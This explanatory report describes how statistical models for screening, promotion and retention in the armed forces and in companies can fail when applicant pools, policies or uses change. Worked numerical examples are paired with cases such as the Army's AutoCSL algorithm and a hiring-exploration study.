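# How Predictive Models Used in Personnel Decisions Fail When People, Policies or Uses Change

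## How personnel prediction models are built and used

A personnel prediction model is a statistical procedure that uses an employer's existing records on a person to estimate the likelihood of a later event, such as passing a training course, winning a promotion or resigning. Armed forces are well placed to build such models because they promote almost entirely from within and keep long, fairly uniform records on everyone who serves. Large civilian employers build similar models for hiring and retention.

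All of these models make predictions from past records, so they work to the extent that current people, rules and jobs resemble the ones in those records. They can fail when different people apply, when a policy changes what a record means or what leads to success, when candidates change their behaviour in response to the scores, or when an institution uses a score for a decision nobody tested it on.

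### From past records to a decision

Suppose a school wants to predict who will pass a demanding course. Its analysts collect the files of people who took the course before, and these files are the training data. From each file they take facts the school had before the course began, such as a test score, and the result, pass or fail. The earlier facts are the predictors, X, and the result is the outcome, Y. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that connects the two, and that rule is the trained model. When a new candidate applies, the school feeds the person's predictors into the model and gets a score, often a probability. The school picks a threshold, say 50%, above which a candidate counts as promising. Finally, an officer looks at the result, and perhaps at the rest of the file, and decides whether to admit the candidate.

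A model with only one predictor, whether a candidate belongs to group A or group B, is enough to show much of what can go wrong. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 past candidates were in group A, and 560 of them (70%) passed the course. The other 200 were in group B, and 80 of them (40%) passed. In total, 640 candidates (64%) passed. Based on the group pass rates, the course model gives everyone in group A a score of 70% and everyone in group B a score of 40%.

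At a threshold of 50%, the school admits all the As and none of the Bs, and turns away 80 people in every 1,000 who would have passed. At 30%, it admits everybody. The school can't tell from its records which threshold is better, because that depends on how much it loses when someone it admits fails and how much it loses when it turns away someone who would have passed.

Analysts judge a model like this by several measures. The table shows five of them for the course model at the 50% threshold, with "pass" as the outcome to detect.

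| Measure | Definition | Course model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that turn out right | (560 + 120) / 1,000 = 68% |
| Precision | Of the people marked as likely to pass, the share who pass | 560 / 800 = 70% |
| Recall | Of the people who pass, the share marked as likely to pass | 560 / 640 = 87.5% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random passer ranks above a random failer, with ties counting half | 0.60 |
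| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Exact: 70% and 70% for A, 40% and 40% for B |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 0.60 comes from pairing each of the 640 people who passed with each of the 360 who failed, which makes 230,400 pairs. In 67,200 of them, the person who passed is in group A and the person who failed is in group B, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 144,000, both people are in the same group, so they tie. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives 139,200 out of 230,400, or about 0.60.

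The course model is therefore perfectly calibrated but poor at distinguishing between candidates. Conversely, if a programming error halved every score, to 35% and 20%, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but the probabilities would be wrong and a 50% threshold would admit nobody. Accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. Predicting that everyone passes would be right 64% of the time, so the model's 68% is a gain of four percentage points.

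The measures in the table all compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so they don't test whether that outcome was the right one to predict. Personnel files record whether someone passed a course, but usually not whether they lead well under pressure. For qualities like this, analysts use a proxy outcome, which is a recorded substitute such as a past promotion or a board's score. A model can predict the proxy very well and still be a poor guide to the quality the institution wanted.

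### Four uses of a score

Institutions use these scores in four main ways, and the same error has different consequences in each. One is screening, which shortens a long list of candidates before people spend time reviewing it. Institutions rarely reconsider candidates rejected at this stage, so low recall does lasting harm, while a weak candidate who passes will face further checks.

Selection decides who gets the post or the promotion. Boards of officers still do this in the US armed forces, though the evidence they consider changes. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) described a new Joint Warfighter Evaluation, which tests planning and decision-making in simulated combat. Colonels and Navy captains screening for one-star rank will begin to take it in 2027. The Pentagon has not decided how heavily the results should count and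 plans to study the first cycle before setting their weight for later boards. That is sensible because no earlier officer has a score on the new test, so there are no past records from which to learn what a high score predicts.

An individual risk flag marks a serving member for attention, a check or a conversation. One current proposal is in the subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would allow a pilot in which automated analysis of a person's voice helps to choose whom to test for drugs, in place of urinalysis for everyone, and the results could support punishment. Flags for rare events have a problem with precision. Suppose that 20 people in a force of 1,000 have the outcome, and that a flag catches 16 of them while wrongly marking 10% of the other 980. It then marks 114 people, and 98 of them, or 86%, are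 false alarms. (These are invented numbers; the bill gives no error rates.)

Workforce forecasts estimate totals, such as how many people will leave a service next year, so that it can recruit and train replacements. Errors about individuals may cancel out in a total, so a forecast of 100 departures from a unit of 1,000 can be exactly right even if nobody could have named one of the 100. Earlier notice of departures helps these forecasts as much as better statistics do. In April 2026 the Army began to require soldiers to request voluntary retirement between 12 and 24 months ahead, partly to predict losses better, according to Federal News Network's *Army changes voluntary retirement policy* (2026). A model built to forecast totals can easily be used to flag individuals, since a model that adds up each person's chance of leaving also holds a score for each person. The same House text would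 have the Army try out analytics "to inform readiness and retention decisions", which could mean forecasting totals or flagging individuals.

Organisations decide how much a score counts separately from what it is used for. In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) built and tested systems that gave recommendations to Air Force boards for promotion and officer education. They judged the approach feasible. They advised regulating the stakes of the decision and the influence of the model together, starting with limited cases, and giving priority to systems that summarise written records for human readers.

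### AutoCSL, the Army's screening algorithm

The best-documented military example is a screening model. Each year the US Army chooses the lieutenant colonels who will command its battalions. Officers typically hold this command in mid-career, and later promotion often depends on it. A Centralized Selection List (CSL) board used to make the choice by reviewing officers' personnel files. *How the Army picks battalion commanders could get a major overhaul* (Military Times, 2019) reported that 25 senior leaders reviewed nearly 1,000 candidates, spent just over a minute on each before giving a score, and combined their scores into a ranking called the order of merit list.

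The Army then added the Command Assessment Program (CAP), several days of physical, cognitive, written and verbal tests and interviews at Fort Knox. For the first few years, the old board still helped decide whom to invite. The Army was in effect running two boards, and a senior personnel official asked Army Human Resources Command whether automation could replace one of them. The command first used the resulting system, AutoCSL, for the invitation list it published in July 2023.

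DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* gives the fullest account of how it works. The team trained the model on about 300,000 past officer evaluations. It kept three inputs from each:

- the senior rater's narrative, a few hundred characters of free text;
- the senior rater's "block check", a forced choice in which no more than 49% of officers may go in the top box;
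- the same kind of block check by the officer's immediate rater.

The model predicted the score that a human reviewer gave the evaluation. The team chose a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree is a chain of simple questions, which here might include whether the top box is ticked or whether a certain phrase appears in the narrative. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its data, and combining many trees reduces this problem. More complex models did about as well, and the developers preferred one whose scores they could trace and explain to senior leaders. They left race, gender and branch (an officer's field, such as infantry or intelligence) out of the inputs but kept the data to check for bias afterwards.

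McClure (2023), in *Army Human Resources Command uses machine learning algorithm to generate invitations*, wrote that the algorithm replaced eight boards and that the old process took six to eight weeks. The command ran the algorithm on a Thursday night, career managers for the branches checked the list on Friday morning, and the general had the list by about two that afternoon.

As evidence of AutoCSL's quality, the Army reported that it scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of the human score. Neither account gives the length of the scale, and half a point is a much larger error on a five-point scale than on a 100-point scale. Neither account compares AutoCSL with a trivial rule, such as giving every evaluation the average score. If most human scores were close together, that rule would also land within half a point much of the time.

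The figure also applies to single evaluations, but an invited officer has several. In Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*, a former officer who took part in CAP selections said that boards generally looked at five. If misses occurred at random, the chance of all five scores being within half a point would be 0.964 to the fifth power, or 83%, and about one officer in six would have at least one score further off. Some of those misses would offset each other in the total, but not if they all had the same cause.

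Most importantly, the 96.4% figure measures agreement with past boards. The board's score is a proxy outcome that stands in for success in command, which was not in the model's data. In an invented example, a board judges 70% of officers correctly, and a model matches the board's verdict 96% of the time, with departures unrelated to which officers are actually good. The model is then right when it copies a correct verdict (0.96 × 0.70 = 67.2%) or departs from a wrong one (0.04 × 0.30 = 1.2%), for a total of 68.4%. A perfect copy would be right 70% of the time. The Army cannot determine from the agreement rate whether the board's true accuracy is 70%, 55% or 90%.

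The board's score may not have been a close proxy. Task & Purpose reports that an officer the board ranked last of 30 came first in the CAP assessment. This is one case, told by two generals who had championed CAP, and CAP's ranking is a composite of test results, not a record of how anyone commanded. Still, it shows that two serious attempts to measure the same quality can disagree completely about one person. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the team, told DefenseScoop that in several cases the model had scored an evaluation more fairly than a harsh reviewer had. If she was right, those cases lowered the 96.4% figure even though the error was not the model's.

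A direct test would need to define success in command, measure it for officers who went on to command, and compare the results with their scores. Even then, officers who never got a command would have no results to compare, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

Army leaders also cited how few corrections they had to make as a sign of the list's quality. They made a little more than a dozen substitutions to the first list, according to DefenseScoop. Pilgrim (2023), in *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections*, reports somewhat different numbers, which came from Colonel Bob O'Brien, the program's director. He counted one officer whom the algorithm should have considered but did not, and 18 "walk-ons" who joined with the endorsement of a three-star general. O'Brien took the small number of walk-ons as evidence that the list was "pretty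 accurate". This is weak evidence, because the count depends on how many disappointed officers knew a three-star general willing to endorse them, and it leaves out anyone whom the human reviewers also overlooked.

In a later year, which the Army has not identified, the algorithm left out more than 30 military intelligence officers, and staff had to invite them manually. In Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*, Major General Hope Rampy, the head of Human Resources Command, attributed the omissions to differences in how raters in certain branches word their reports. The designers had excluded branch from the inputs, but the narratives still partly reflected it. In a pool of a thousand, 30 omissions would be only 3%, so the algorithm could have high overall accuracy even if nearly all its errors affected one group.

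### What has happened since

The program that AutoCSL served, the Command Assessment Program (CAP), no longer exists. The Army made it an enduring program on 16 January 2025, days before the change of administration (U.S. Army, 2025, *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program*). The new Army secretary put it under review that summer, and the Army had cancelled it by early September, according to Fletcher (2025) in *Army cancels Biden-era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias*. The Army went back to CSL boards, and a spokesman told Task & Purpose that the boards would not use earlier CAP results.

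In May 2025, the Army personnel message *MILPER Number 25-168* (2025) told colonels competing for command in fiscal year 2027 to expect an assessment at CAP in October, with invitations depending on past performance. CAP ended mid-cycle, before October. *MILPER Number 26-009* (2026) then announced that the Chief of Staff had approved the year's order of merit lists for colonels and lieutenant colonels on 12 January 2026.

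It is less clear what happened to the algorithm. The press reports on the end of CAP do not mention it, and the Army built it to choose whom to invite to the assessment, a step that no longer exists. Rampy said in October 2025 that the Army had used it for four years, which does not quite fit a first live run in July 2023 unless she was counting development. MeriTalk reported her as saying that refinements had cut the number of wrongly excluded officers from over 30 to fewer than five a year, because "you can retrain it". Neither she nor other officials have said publicly whether the restored boards use it.

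The Army is extending the approach to enlisted soldiers. At the same October 2025 meeting, officials described a pilot for the boards that promote noncommissioned officers, part of a wider effort called Comprehensive Board Reform and Analysis. These boards must give a ranking score to thousands of soldiers, many of whom have no realistic chance of promotion that year. The software checks records for prerequisites such as particular schools or experience in a leadership post, and according to Task & Purpose, it also scores evaluation reports automatically. An error about whether a soldier attended a school is easy to prove because attendance is a matter of fact. But a score for a written report is a prediction of what a reader would have thought of it, so it has the same proxy problem as AutoCSL.

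Officials said that the software ignores names, branches and ranks and that people can override it at each step. They hope to apply the lessons to officer promotions but say they first need authority from Congress. Federal law governs officer promotion boards (Title 10, sections 611 to 618), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. AutoCSL's list, by contrast, determined only who could attend an assessment.

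The Air Force is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, described experiments with automating parts of the officer promotion process. He also described an "AI Action Team" that had grown from about 30 people to about 100. Military Times reported him as saying that the service was automating background work so that board members could see the relevant facts more easily, and was "not letting AI pick". He gave no test results. The Navy had just expanded a pilot program that recommends a sailor's next job based on skills and experience.

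### When the training data and the present differ

The Army retrained AutoCSL each year, and one of its developers explained why: organisations and the terms that raters use keep changing. Probability notation makes it possible to say exactly what has changed. Write P(X) for the mix of people, that is, how common each value of the predictors is. Write P(Y|X) for the chance of the outcome for a person with given predictors. The joint pattern of predictors and outcomes is then

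P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

In the course example P(X) is the pair of shares, 80% A and 20% B, and P(Y|X) is the pair of pass rates, 70% and 40%. The share of all candidates who are A and pass is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Adding the Bs who pass gives the overall rate:

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64.

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in the training data and their joint distribution where the model is used. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In the course example, if more Bs apply, the shares of 0.80 and 0.20 change, but As still pass at 70% and Bs at 40%. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). In the example, the pass rate of 0.70 or 0.40 changes, perhaps because the school has made the course harder.

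After a pure covariate shift, the course model's two scores are still correct for each person, but figures the school worked out from the old mix of candidates, such as the number of graduates to expect, are wrong. After a concept shift, the scores themselves are wrong, and a candidate with a score of 70% no longer has a 70% chance of graduating.

Army command selection may be a case of covariate shift. The share of eligible officers who declined to compete for battalion command averaged around 40% from 2019, then rose to 54% in 2024, according to Task & Purpose's *Army program that includes peer reviews ahead of command selection*. If the officers who declined had different files from those who competed, the pool that AutoCSL scored differed from that of earlier years. The Army has not published a comparison of the two groups' files, which would show whether this happened.

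These definitions are standard in machine learning, with small variations. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept drift" only for cases in which P(X) stays fixed. It also lists label shift, in which P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. In practice, both factors often change together.

Their own study is from education, but it measures how a model's performance changes as the model ages, which the published accounts of AutoCSL do not. They took five school years of data from an online learning platform and trained several kinds of model to predict whether a student would answer the next exercise correctly. They then tested each model on data from the year it was trained on and from later years. Every model's AUROC fell with age. It fell by roughly 0.03 for the most stable model, which had about 2,000 adjustable parameters,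 and by roughly 0.17 for the largest, which had over 12 million.

The paper interprets this as vulnerability to concept drift, but its comparison cannot separate concept drift from covariate shift because the students also changed. The platform's data covered about 437,500 students in 2020–21 and about 51,000 in 2023–24.

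## People and careers missing from the training data

Covariate shift does the least harm when the model's predictors include whatever sets the new people apart. Suppose that the next 1,000 candidates for the course are 40% from group A and 60% from group B, and that As still pass at 70% and Bs at 40%. The overall pass rate falls from 64% to

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.52.

The course model uses group as a predictor, so it gives 400 people a score of 70% and 600 people a score of 40%. These scores correctly predict a total of 520 graduates. A model with no record of the group can only give everyone the old average of 64%, so a school that relies on it would plan for 640 graduates and get 520.

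For the model without the group, this is concept shift rather than covariate shift, because people with identical inputs used to pass at 64% and now pass at 52%. The same event can therefore be either kind of shift, depending on what the files record. A check on the model's inputs would find nothing unusual, because the field that changed is not one of them.

Several of the course model's own measures also change with the new intake.

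| Measure at the 50% threshold | Old intake (80% A) | New intake (40% A) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Exact | Exact |
| Accuracy | 68% | 64% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 87.5% | 54% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| People turned away who would have passed | 80 | 240 |

AUROC rises because a larger share of the pairs now contains one A and one B, and those are the only pairs the model can rank. A school that tracked only AUROC would think the model had improved, even though the model's threshold was rejecting three times as many capable people as before.

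### Reweighting old records

If the school knows the new mix before any of the new candidates finish the course, it can adjust its old records to match. Write p(x) for the share of old records with predictors x, and q(x) for the share of new candidates with the same predictors. Each old record then gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

An old A record counts as 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 of a person, and an old B record counts as 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. The 560 As who passed now count as 280 and the 80 Bs who passed count as 240, so the reweighted records give 520 passes in 1,000, or 52%. The method needs no outcomes from the new candidates, but it assumes that the pass rate within each group has stayed the same, and it can correct only for differences recorded in the files.

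Reweighting makes the forecast less precise because a few records now have much of the influence on the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, so the 1,000 old records give about the same precision as 500 records drawn from the new mix. If only two of the old candidates had been Bs, each would have a weight of 300, and the forecast for most of the new intake would depend on how two people happened to do.

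If the old data contain no Bs, p(B) is zero and the weight for Bs is undefined. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, or of common support. Software may not report an error, because it has no B records to weight. Suppose all 1,000 old candidates were As and 700 passed. Each gets a weight of 0.4, and the weighted pass rate is 280 out of 400, or 70%, but that figure describes only the As. The problem shows up in the sum of the weights, which is 400 when the intake is 1,000. The school can conclude only that between 280 and 880 people will pass, with 280 if no Bs pass and 880 if they all do.

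A trained model gives a score even to a person unlike anyone in its training data. A decision tree assigns that person to whichever branch matches their characteristics, and a linear formula extrapolates beyond the range of its data. The score alone doesn't show whether the data included thousands of similar people or none.

Large datasets can also have too few records of some groups. Alzate Vanegas (2020), in *Classification Trees Outperform Logistic Regression Predictions of Attrition*, studied 39,043 people who had signed up for the US Marine Corps but could still drop out before starting training, and about 12.6% of them did. Among the four largest categories of recruit, the rate ranged from about 4% in one category of regulars to 19% in one category of reservists. Only two recruits were listed for the merchant marine. Neither dropped out, but a 0% attrition rate among two people is almost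 no evidence of how likely others in that category are to leave. Alzate Vanegas also tried to predict why people left, but some reasons had so few cases that several of the models never predicted that anyone would leave.

Models can perform worse on people who arrive after the training data was collected, as a retail case shows. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined an American online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its training data covered people who first bought between January and September 2012, when no promotion exceeded a 20% discount. That October the company launched a "buy one, get two free" offer. For customers who joined after the offer began, the better of two models had an AUROC of 0.686, down from 0.736.

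When the researchers plotted the customers' recorded characteristics in two dimensions, the old and new groups barely overlapped. Such plots can exaggerate gaps, but no earlier customer had seen a comparable offer. Some predictors had also changed meaning. Large discounts sent by email had been associated with a higher chance of leaving, but were now associated with a lower one. Reweighting cannot correct for that change, and the study does not show how much of the loss came from each cause.

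### Careers without precedent

On 30 December 2025 the U.S. Army announced a new career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in artificial intelligence and machine learning. According to the Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), it would pick the first volunteers from January 2026 and move them into the field by the end of the fiscal year in September. No officer has yet spent a career as a 49B, so p(49B) is zero in any set of past promotions or resignations.

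These officers bring files from their earlier branches, and a retention or promotion model could produce scores from those files. Nobody knows whether a given evaluation or number of years in service means the same for a 49B as for an infantry officer. An analyst could use records from an older technical field, but that would assume the two fields are alike, and only years of 49B outcomes could test the assumption. Even the first outcomes will describe an unusual group, because the first members are volunteers and the Army said that people with advanced technical backgrounds would be especially competitive. This case illustrates missing data, and no model is known to have failed on it.

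Prediction is also difficult when a person's file has the usual fields but their career is unusual. The Army's AI Scholars program sends junior officers to graduate school for two years, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, and then to the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center for two more. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, a graduate of the program, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that only four of the first seven scholars considered for on-time promotion to major were selected, compared with more than 80% of captains in general.

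He blames the timetable and the ratings. The promotion board meets about four and a half years after an officer becomes a captain. Before then, the officer must spend about six months in professional schooling and at least 12 months in a "key developmental" job. With the program's four years, that adds up to about five and a half years, a year more than the officer has. Graduate school also leaves two years without ratings. Afterwards, all the scholars compete with one another at the center, where a senior rater may give the top mark to no more than half.

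Suppose a center has 20 officers, 16 of whom would earn the top mark in an ordinary unit. Under that cap, at most ten can get it, so at least six of the 16 receive a lower mark because of where they served. A reader who assumes they served in an ordinary unit will underrate them.

The promotion figures are weak evidence. If each of seven officers had an independent 80% chance of promotion, four or fewer would be promoted about 15% of the time by luck alone. Fairbank also advocates changing the program. But his account of the timetable does not depend on the seven results, and the mismatch he describes would affect a model as much as a board.

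People made these promotion decisions, and Fairbank's article mentions no predictive model. If the Army trained a model on ordinary careers to predict the board's choices, the model might correctly predict that a scholar with a lower mark and no key developmental job would miss promotion. That prediction would be accurate about promotion, the proxy for ability, but would repeat any mistake the board made about the officer's ability.

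### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Rejected candidates leave a different gap, because the data include their files without their outcomes. At the 50% threshold, the school admits only As, so from then on it records results only for As. Its estimate for Bs stays at 40% however many apply, even if later Bs are better prepared.

These selective labels can also distort the data a model starts from. Suppose 1,000 Bs applied, and interviewers picked the 200 in the old records because they seemed most determined, a quality the interviewers did not write down. Of those 200, 80 passed. If the other 800 would have passed at 20%, the true rate for all B applicants is (80 + 160) / 1,000 = 24%. A model that replaces the interviewers and scores every B at 40% would greatly overestimate the pass rate, but a test on the old records would still show perfect calibration.

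Whether admitted applicants are a fair guide to rejected ones depends on how the interviewers chose. If they chose at random or only on facts in the file, people with the same file have the same chance of passing whether or not they were admitted. If they used unrecorded information, the admitted group is not a fair guide. Counting every rejected applicant as a failure does not solve this problem, because it assumes every rejection was correct. Predicting the earlier decision itself, as AutoCSL does with board scores, gives the analyst a label for everyone who faced a board but does not show whether the board was right.

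### Range restriction

Selection also makes a useful predictor look weak. If a school admits only people with high test scores, its students' scores are similar, so they explain little of the difference in how well the students do. Psychologists call this range restriction. They usually measure how well a test predicts performance by the correlation between the two, which they call the test's validity. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means there is a perfect positive one.

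Let r be the correlation among the people selected, and let u be the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. When the school selected people directly on the test, the estimated correlation among all applicants is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

The formula follows from a straight-line relationship between score and performance. Choosing people by score narrows the spread of scores but does not move the line or change the scatter around it. If the variance of performance among those selected is 1, scores account for r² of it and scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Among all applicants, the spread of scores is u times as wide, so the part due to scores becomes r²u² while the scatter remains 1 − r². Dividing ru by the square root of the new total, r²u² + 1 − r², gives R.

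With r = 0.25 and u = 1.5, R is 0.375 / 1.038, or about 0.36. The share of variance that the test accounts for doubles, from about 6% to 13%, without any change in the test.

The result holds only if people were selected on this test alone, the line is straight across the whole range of scores, and the scatter around it is the same at every score. The analyst must also know the spread of scores among real applicants. Nobody observed how the low scorers would have performed, so the formula extends the line into a range where there is no data, much as a model does when it scores someone unlike its training cases.

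Researchers dispute the use of such corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that psychologists had overcorrected for decades. Reviews that pool many validity studies often took a value of u from the few that reported one and applied it to the rest. But many of the rest gave a new test to current employees, whom the employer had hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores are correlated.

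The table applies Sackett and colleagues' method to an employer that hired the top half of its applicants.

| Correlation between the basis for hiring and the new test | Spread of test scores left among those hired | u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (hired on the test itself) | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.87 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 0.71 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 92% | 1.1 |

The highest correlation they could find between different kinds of selection method was about 0.50, which puts most studies of current employees in the bottom row or below it. They therefore recommended no correction for such studies unless credible figures for applicants exist. On this basis, the estimated average validity of many methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Most methods that had ranked high still did, and structured interviews ranked first.

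Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objected that this advice is too sweeping because restriction differs by type of test. The spread among employees averages about 90% of the spread among applicants for personality measures but only about 70% for tests of cognitive ability, which makes u about 1.1 and 1.4. They also expected correlations above 0.50 to become common as employers compare new versions of a test with old ones or hire on a combination of tests. If the basis for hiring is an equal mix of two tests, its correlation with either is 0.71 when the two are unrelated and 0.87 when they correlate at 0.50. They added that older reviews found similar validities in studies of applicants and studies of employees, which is hard to explain if restriction was substantial only in the applicant studies.

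Criticism also came from the other direction. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates but called any use of corrected validities for selection a dubious practice.

An employer that keeps every applicant's scores can avoid much of this argument by measuring u directly. Without those scores, Oh and colleagues would use the spread in a national reference group and reduce it somewhat, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. Sackett and colleagues were sceptical of this.

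The choice of reference figure sometimes hardly matters, as with the Marine recruits. Their scores on the military entrance test are percentiles, which have a standard deviation of about 29 in the population that defines the scale. The recruits' standard deviation was 21.3, so the ratio u is roughly 1.35, or 1.2 if the reference figure is cut by 10%. The test's correlation with dropping out was 0.04, and correcting it with either value of u raises it only to about 0.05.

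Correcting for the effects of selection is harder for military careers than for a single hiring decision, because an officer has passed through a commissioning source, several promotion boards and perhaps a screening list. Oh and colleagues note that the usual corrections do not directly fit selection in several stages. They also note that direct selection on a predictor lowers its correlation with the outcome but does not bias the slope of the regression line. A drop in correlation after an institution starts selecting on a score therefore does not by itself show that the score has stopped predicting the outcome.

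### Selecting some candidates in order to learn

Corrections work with the outcomes an institution already has. An institution can also collect the missing ones by accepting some people whose chances are uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

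The researchers trained a conventional model on applicants from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. Its AUROC was 0.64. A second model started from the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose characteristics were rare in the training data. Both models then picked candidates from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained each model with the known outcomes of its picks.

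In a simplified version of the bonus, the school in the course example admits applicants if the upper end of a 95% range around their estimated pass rate, rather than the estimate itself, is above a threshold of 50%. Suppose the old records contain only ten Bs, of whom four passed. The estimate is 40%, but the upper end is about 70%, so the school admits some Bs. If they pass more often than estimated, the school will learn this from the new records. If they keep passing at 40%, the upper end falls to about 47% by the time the school has records for 200 Bs, and it stops admitting them.

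| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% (observed) |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The exploring model was not instructed to favour them, but its predictors included race and ethnicity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell to 14%.

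The two hiring rates call for caution because most of the people the models picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by reweighting the applicants who were interviewed to resemble the models' picks. This works only if every pick had some chance of being interviewed by the recruiters, and the researchers reported that every pick did. It also requires that recruiters did not choose interviewees using unrecorded information. To check this, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. If recruiters were spotting hidden quality, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but they did not.

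A further comparison, which relied less on that assumption, looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. Of those with high scores from the exploring model, 8.5% were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the same direction as the main result but much smaller, and the standard errors are large enough that it could be due to chance.

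The evidence that exploration protects against change comes mostly from a simulation. The researchers altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model detected the change sooner because it was already selecting more Black applicants for interviews, while the conventional model adjusted slowly. In the real data, neither model showed visible learning over the 16 months.

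Nobody used either model to make live decisions. Being hired is also a proxy outcome, since it depends on the company's own judgement and on whether the person accepts. Only 296 people in the training data had a job performance rating, too few to train a model on. The method suits decisions where results come quickly and mistakes are tolerable, such as whether to offer someone an interview or a place on a short course. Exploring with battalion commands would take years to produce results and would put soldiers under the officers being tried out.

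### Testing on people from elsewhere

Analysts often test a model on a random part of their records that they have set aside. As Duan and colleagues point out, this assumes that future data will look like the old data. They recommend testing under simulated shifts and reporting the worst result next to the average. For the course model, accuracy is 70% among As and 60% among Bs. Analysts can use those two figures to calculate its accuracy for any mix of the groups, whereas the overall 68% applies only to the old mix.

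A stricter test leaves out a whole school, unit or employer, trains the model on the others and then scores the people left out. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2021), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, gives an example of an error this test could catch. A model might link trainees' poor performance to hot weather when the real cause is that summer classes have more students per instructor. It would then score summer trainees too low at a school where that ratio stays the same all year. A random split of the original school's records would not reveal the error, because hot weather and crowded classes go together in both halves.

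Testing on a later year, as the hiring study did, is an intermediate step. In *Who Leaves?*, Falk (2023) trained models on Marine Corps records from fiscal years 2017 to 2019 to predict which enlisted Marines would leave before their contracts ended, then tested them on 2020. The best models underestimated the total number of departures that year by 4%, compared with 12% for the averages the Marine Corps was using, but they identified only about 45% of the individuals who left. The test data came from a later year but still covered only Marines, with the same contracts and record system, so the result does not show how the models would perform with soldiers or sailors.

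## Changes in doctrine, duties and incentives

A model can also fail when the candidates are the same kind of people as before. Suppose that the next 1,000 candidates for the course are again 80% from group A and 20% from group B, but the school has written a new syllabus to match a new doctrine. As now pass at 50% instead of 70%, and Bs pass at 55% instead of 40%. The overall pass rate is

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.51.

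The course model still scores As at 70% and Bs at 40%, so it predicts 640 graduates, but the school gets 510. This is concept shift, because P(Y|X) has changed while P(X) has stayed the same. The model also ranks the groups in the wrong order, since Bs now do better than As.

| Measure at the 50% threshold | Old syllabus | New syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Exact | A: 70% predicted, 50% pass; B: 40% predicted, 55% pass |
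| Accuracy | 68% | 49% |
| Precision | 70% | 50% |
| Recall | 87.5% | 78% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| People turned away who would have passed | 80 | 110 |

An AUROC of 0.48 is slightly worse than guessing, yet the model's inputs and scores look normal. The intake is still 80% As and the average score is still 64%. Reweighting the old records doesn't help, because the old and new mixes are the same, so every old record gets a weight of 1.

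Only new results can reveal the problem, and a school that admits only As gets no results for Bs. The school can correct the As' score to 50%, but the corrected model will still rank As above Bs.

Changes to career rules can have the same effect. Army officers have traditionally competed for promotion within a single year group, under pressure to move up or leave. Under that system, missing a promotion may be a strong sign that an officer will soon leave. *Army launches 'adaptive promotion model' pilot for officers* (Brown and Eggerton, 2025) describes a trial that gives Army doctors and dentists up to five chances at each grade. Missing a promotion may be a much weaker sign in the trial, because an officer who misses the first chance can have four more. A model trained on records from the old system could therefore predict too many departures, even though promotions are recorded as accurately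 as before.

### The Army's Retention Prediction Model

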